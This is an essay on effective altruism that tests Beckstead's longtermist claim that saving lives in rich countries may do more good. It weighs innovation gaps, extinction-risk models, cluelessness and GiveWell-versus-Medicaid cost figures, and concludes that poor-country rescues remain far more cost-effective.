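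AlexHT is right that the phrase limits the claim to one factor, and philosophers need such phrases. But a donor needs to know how that factor compares with cost. Suppose, for illustration, that saving a life costs 100 times as much in a rich country. A donor with a fixed budget would then do more good in the rich country only if saving each life there did more than 100 times as much good, including its effects on others. Garrison likewise said that money should go to poor countries unless the knock-on effects are large enough to offset the difference in cost.

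Balwit assumes that the ripple effects of saving a life in a rich country don't outweigh the higher cost. Many people would agree with her, but a longtermist has to argue for it, because on Beckstead's view the effects on later generations could be far larger than the benefit to the person saved. Beckstead says only that saving the life in the rich country is "substantially" more important, which could mean twice as important or a thousand times. Readers would have learned about the cost from Garrison's parenthesis, but not whether the ripple effects outweigh it. The parenthesis also wouldn't have satisfied Torres, who objects to the ranking even when the costs are equal.

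## Whether saving lives in rich countries would do more for the far future

Even if all lives have equal worth, Beckstead's ranking still depends on how much more a survivor in a rich country contributes, whether that makes the far future better, and whether anyone can foresee that effect. For a donor, the cost of each rescue also matters.

### How much more a survivor in a rich country contributes

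A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Helping animals or saving human lives in high income countries is arguably better…*, gives a rough measure of the gap in innovation. In 2015 high-income countries had about 4,120 researchers per million people, 13 times as many as lower-middle-income countries. Ethiopia had 91 per million in 2017, about 2% of the high-income level.

The gap in income is just as wide. In 2021 income per person was about $2,300 in Ethiopia and $700 in Burundi, in 2017 dollars. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, uses $50,000 as its benchmark income for a rich country and estimates that people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly are roughly 100 times poorer. Income per person is only a rough guide to output per worker, because the share of people who work varies between countries, but that variation could not explain gaps this large.

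So Beckstead is right about the averages. They are also some evidence about an individual, because a worker's output depends partly on the machines, laboratories and institutions around them, and a child who grows up in a rich country will probably use these. But a health programme doesn't save a random sample of the country's people. Medicaid, for example, is public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, so the adults it saves probably earn less than average. A survivor may also take a job that somebody else would have done nearly as well.

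Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, come closer to separating a person's talent from the place they come from. They studied all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants everywhere face the same six problems, worth 42 points in total, so their scores can be used to compare teenage talent across countries. The two economists traced who earned a doctorate in mathematics and counted each person's mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. They compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score and competed in the same year.

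Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics than contestants from high-income countries with equal scores. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. If everyone had produced at the same rate as contestants from high-income countries, the group would have published about 10% more and received about 17% more citations.

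These results support Beckstead's view that the same talent yields more research in a richer setting, but they suggest a much smaller gap than the national averages do. The 34% shortfall in publications means the high-income contestants published about one and a half times as much, and the 56% shortfall in citations means they were cited a little over twice as often. By contrast, Ethiopia's shortfall in researchers per head is nearly fifty-fold.

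The study probably understates the total effect of poverty, because anyone who reaches the Olympiad has already overcome many obstacles. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Agarwal and Gaule also cannot say how much of the gap comes from worse universities, because contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder to reach the same scores as more able contestants, or may prefer careers that pay sooner.

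The study also implies that if poor countries contain many gifted people who never get to use their gifts, finding and teaching them could do a great deal for innovation. Agarwal and Gaule suggest fellowships and places at leading universities. This complicates Beckstead's comparison, because someone who wants larger ripple effects could fund gifted people from poor countries instead of saving lives in rich ones.

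### Whether faster development makes extinction less likely

Larger effects are better only if they are good effects. Beckstead explains on pages 71 and 72 of the dissertation why he thinks faster development might matter for the far future. He says that past technological progress allowed astronomers to track dangerous asteroids sooner, and that faster progress might get humanity past a critical stage before some essential resource ran out. It might also bring forward the surveillance technology or political institutions that would make nuclear war very unlikely.

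He illustrates the last of these with what he calls a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. Suppose that over the next 100 years there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. Suppose also that humanity develops slightly faster and passes through this dangerous period in 99 years, which makes the first war 1% less likely than it would have been. The chance of extinction then falls by

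1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million.

Beckstead had already estimated that humanity can expect to last at least 10 billion (10¹⁰) years. Multiplying this by 10⁻⁸ gives 100 expected years of civilisation. Arriving one year early is therefore worth 100 years, almost entirely because it makes extinction less likely.

A few crude assumptions let us estimate this for one person. Suppose that the population stays constant, that everyone works, and that a year of the whole world's work moves development forward by a year. Each year of an average person's work is then worth 100 years of life for one person, and a 40-year career is worth 4,000. Someone who produces four times the world average would add 16,000 years of life, and someone who produces a tenth of the average would add 400. On these assumptions, the ripple effects are far larger than the direct benefit of saving the life,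 and they are 40 times larger in the rich country than in the poor one.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 10 billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of this kind often ignore background risk, the danger from everything else that could destroy humanity later. Avoiding one war gains little if another catastrophe soon follows. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Against Longtermism*, suggests that future generations may face a risk of 1% per century or more. At a constant 1%, humanity could expect to last only about 10,000 more years, and Beckstead's one-in-100-million reduction would add less than an hour to that figure.

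Beckstead has a partial answer, because his estimate of 10 billion years already allows for a 99% chance that humanity does not last another billion. Nearly all of the estimate comes from a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity lasts 100 trillion years. Anyone who accepts that chance can believe that risk is high in most futures and still reach his result. In a comment below his post, Schwitzgebel concedes that even a small chance of humanity spreading widely through space could outweigh nearer concerns, unless we are radically uncertain about how to bring that about.

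Beckstead also grants that the effect could be negative. He is open to a calculation showing that speeding up development by a year loses 100 expected years, though he thinks it unlikely that the good and bad effects cancel out. Ordinary actions would then still matter greatly for the far future, as he claims, but his comparison between rich and poor countries could reverse. If faster development makes extinction more likely, saving the more productive person does more harm. With the numbers above, the harm from ripple effects would even outweigh the good of saving either person, which few people would accept as a reason to let anybody die.

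Economists have since studied more carefully whether the effect is positive or negative. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts with a model in which the risk of catastrophe at any moment depends only on the level of technology. Some levels are dangerous because people know how to build a weapon but not how to defend against it. The total risk from such a level is its annual risk multiplied by the years spent there, so at 0.1% a year, spending 99 years there instead of 100 lowers the total from 0.1 to 0.099. Beckstead's calculation follows the same logic. Standing still is the worst choice in this model, because if technology stops at a level with any constant risk, catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

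Their second reason for optimism is that as a society grows richer, it values extra consumption less and survival more, so a sensible government will give up a larger share of consumption for safety. Risk may rise at first and later fall. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

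This is the best support for Beckstead's assumption about direction, but it is conditional. If safety policy follows a fixed course regardless of new technology, the effect of growth on risk is ambiguous, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a case in which acceleration turns a finite total risk into certain catastrophe. Their conclusion also weakens if discovery itself is dangerous, as when a laboratory makes a new virus. If each discovery carries the same risk at any speed, making the discoveries faster does not directly lower the total risk, and it may raise the total if running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence.

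*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by contrast, includes a scenario in which advanced AI runs the world without reducing existential risk, and faster growth raises the chance of extinction. The scenario assumes that growth has this effect, so it shows only that the effect of growth on extinction risk depends on how people manage new technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's favourable result applies when technology moves ahead and keeps its lead. If technology moves ahead but then grows more slowly until it is back where it would have been anyway, the effect on total risk is ambiguous even in the simplest version of their model. Edison's light bulb looks like the second case, because somebody else would soon have invented it. A survivor whose discoveries other people would soon have made cannot be credited with a permanent share of the 100 years.

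### Whether anybody can foresee the difference

Some philosophers doubt that we can know anything useful about such remote effects. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, explains why the problem arises even for trivial acts. If you help an old woman across the road, you slightly change the timing of both your days, and then of other people's. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds can change which child they have. Everything that child does, and all that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of your help.

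Greaves rejects the claims that these effects fade with distance or cancel out. The number of people affected grows over the generations, and the sum of independent gains and losses tends to move further from zero as more are added. We therefore cannot be much more than 50% confident that any act will turn out better than the alternative.

However, Greaves argues that we can still decide what to do despite this kind of ignorance. We have no more reason to think that helping the woman will lead to a future tyrant than that failing to help her will. If we treat the two possibilities as equally likely, they cancel out when we compare expected values, and we can decide based on the foreseeable effects. The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, that we should give equal probability to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. The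 principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you might give red a probability of one half, because it is either red or not, or a much lower one, because there are many colours. Greaves replies that a restricted version of the principle is enough for cases like the old woman's.

If she is right, random effects don't weaken Beckstead's argument, because they are equally unpredictable in rich and poor countries. He admits that some people are not productive, but says that we often cannot tell in advance who they will be, so helping people in general still has some expected effect on productivity.

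This answer works for productivity, which economists can measure, but not for the effect of productivity on human survival, because nobody has a sample of civilisations that developed at different speeds. Greaves calls the harder problem "complex" cluelessness, which arises when there are systematic reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects and no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of preventing child deaths from malaria, which might cause a lasting increase in the world's population. Beckstead's comparison has the same difficulty, because innovation might end a dangerous period sooner but also produces new dangers.

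Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, where he argues that we have no good reason to expect anything we can do now to have a non-negligible positive influence a billion years from now. In an earlier post, he recommended looking ahead several decades to a hundred years. The productive survivor may still do more for other people over that period, but most of the value in Beckstead's calculation comes later.

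Uncertainty shrinks the expected ripple effects even on a less extreme view than Schwitzgebel's. If you are 60% confident that faster development reduces the risk of extinction by Beckstead's amount, and 40% confident that it increases the risk by the same amount, the expected effects fall by four-fifths, from 16,000 and 400 life-years to 3,200 and 80. If your confidence is split evenly, they fall to zero. Complex cluelessness is a worse problem, because people don't know how confident to be in either direction.

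According to Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Greaves's own response is to look for projects that aim at the long term from the start. A longtermist who follows this advice has little reason to compare saving lives in rich and poor countries, since neither is likely to be the best way to influence the far future.

### What the difference would have to be worth

Even if the ripple effects are as large and as good as Beckstead's calculation implies, saving a life in a rich country is the better use of money only if its total benefits, ripple effects included, exceed those of saving a life in a poor country by a larger factor than its costs do.

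As an illustration, if each rescue gives the person saved 55 years of life, and the ripple benefits are the 16,000 and 400 life-years given above, the rich-country rescue yields 16,055 life-years and the poor-country rescue 455. The rich-country rescue then does about 35 times as much good, but if it costs $1,000,000 and the other costs $5,000, it also costs 200 times as much. A million dollars would therefore buy 16,055 life-years in the rich country and 91,000 in the poor one, nearly six times as many.

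The benefit ratio hardly depends on the figure of 55 years. Open Philanthropy describes three ways of counting the years lost when a young child dies of malaria, which give 51, 68 and more than 84 years. If any of these is used for both people, the ratio stays between about 33 and 36, because the ripple effects make up nearly all of the larger total.

The costs matter much more, and the real gap appears wider than in the illustration. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), its grants in 2022–2024 saved a life for an estimated $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 through mosquito nets. For the United States, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* gives a direct budgetary cost of about $5.4 million for each life saved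 by expanding Medicaid.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a higher figure, currently $14.2 million, as the value of preventing one death when the department assesses regulations and investments. Many measures cost less than that per death prevented, so the figure is closer to the most the department would consider worth paying than to a typical cost.

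| Cost per life, rich country | Cost per life, poor country | Cost ratio | Advantage of the poor country per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (illustration) | $5,000 (illustration) | 200 | about 6 times |
| $5.4 million (Medicaid) | $5,500 | about 980 | about 28 times |
| $5.4 million (Medicaid) | $3,500 | about 1,540 | about 44 times |
| $14.2 million (official valuation) | $5,500 | about 2,580 | about 73 times |

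These comparisons are somewhat unfair to rich countries, because GiveWell looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, while Medicaid has other purposes too. If the benefit ratio is 35, a programme in a rich country would do more good per dollar if it saved a life for less than about $194,000, using GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life, or less than about $123,000, using its figure of $3,500. Some neglected public health measure might be that cheap.

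Making the far future more valuable does not much strengthen the case for saving lives in rich countries. If both ripple benefits were a million times larger, the benefit ratio would rise only from 35 to 40, because the ripple effects differ by a factor of 40. To outweigh the Medicaid cost ratio of 980, a survivor in a rich country would need ripple effects of nearly 450,000 life-years, about 1,100 times those of a survivor in a poor country. The gaps in income and in researchers per head are far smaller than that. If faster development brings progress forward without affecting extinction, so that a year's speed-up is worth one year instead of 100, the ripple benefits fall to 160 life-years in the rich country and 4 in the poor one, and the benefit ratio falls to less than 4.

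The Forum post on high-income countries reaches a different result by assuming that the cost of saving a life rises in proportion to a country's income. If the benefits to growth rise in the same proportion, a dollar spent saving lives does as much for growth in a rich country as in a poor one. The post finds a slight advantage for rich countries because people there live longer and so work longer, but its author is unsure whether the conclusion is right.

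The assumption about cost does not fit the charities that donors can choose. If the official American valuation of a life fell in proportion to income, it would be $142,000 in a country with a hundredth of American income, about 26 times the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets. Poor countries still have ways to save lives that cost far less than their own people would probably think worth paying.

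The result depends most on the 400 life-years assigned to the survivor in the poor country. If that person had no effect on later generations, the factor of 40 would no longer limit the comparison, and saving the life in the rich country would be the better use of money, even at Medicaid's cost, once its ripple effects passed about 54,000 life-years. But the effects of saving lives in poor countries would have to be close to zero, or harmful, while those in rich countries remained large and good. That is a much stronger claim than Beckstead's, which is that the effects are smaller in poor countries.
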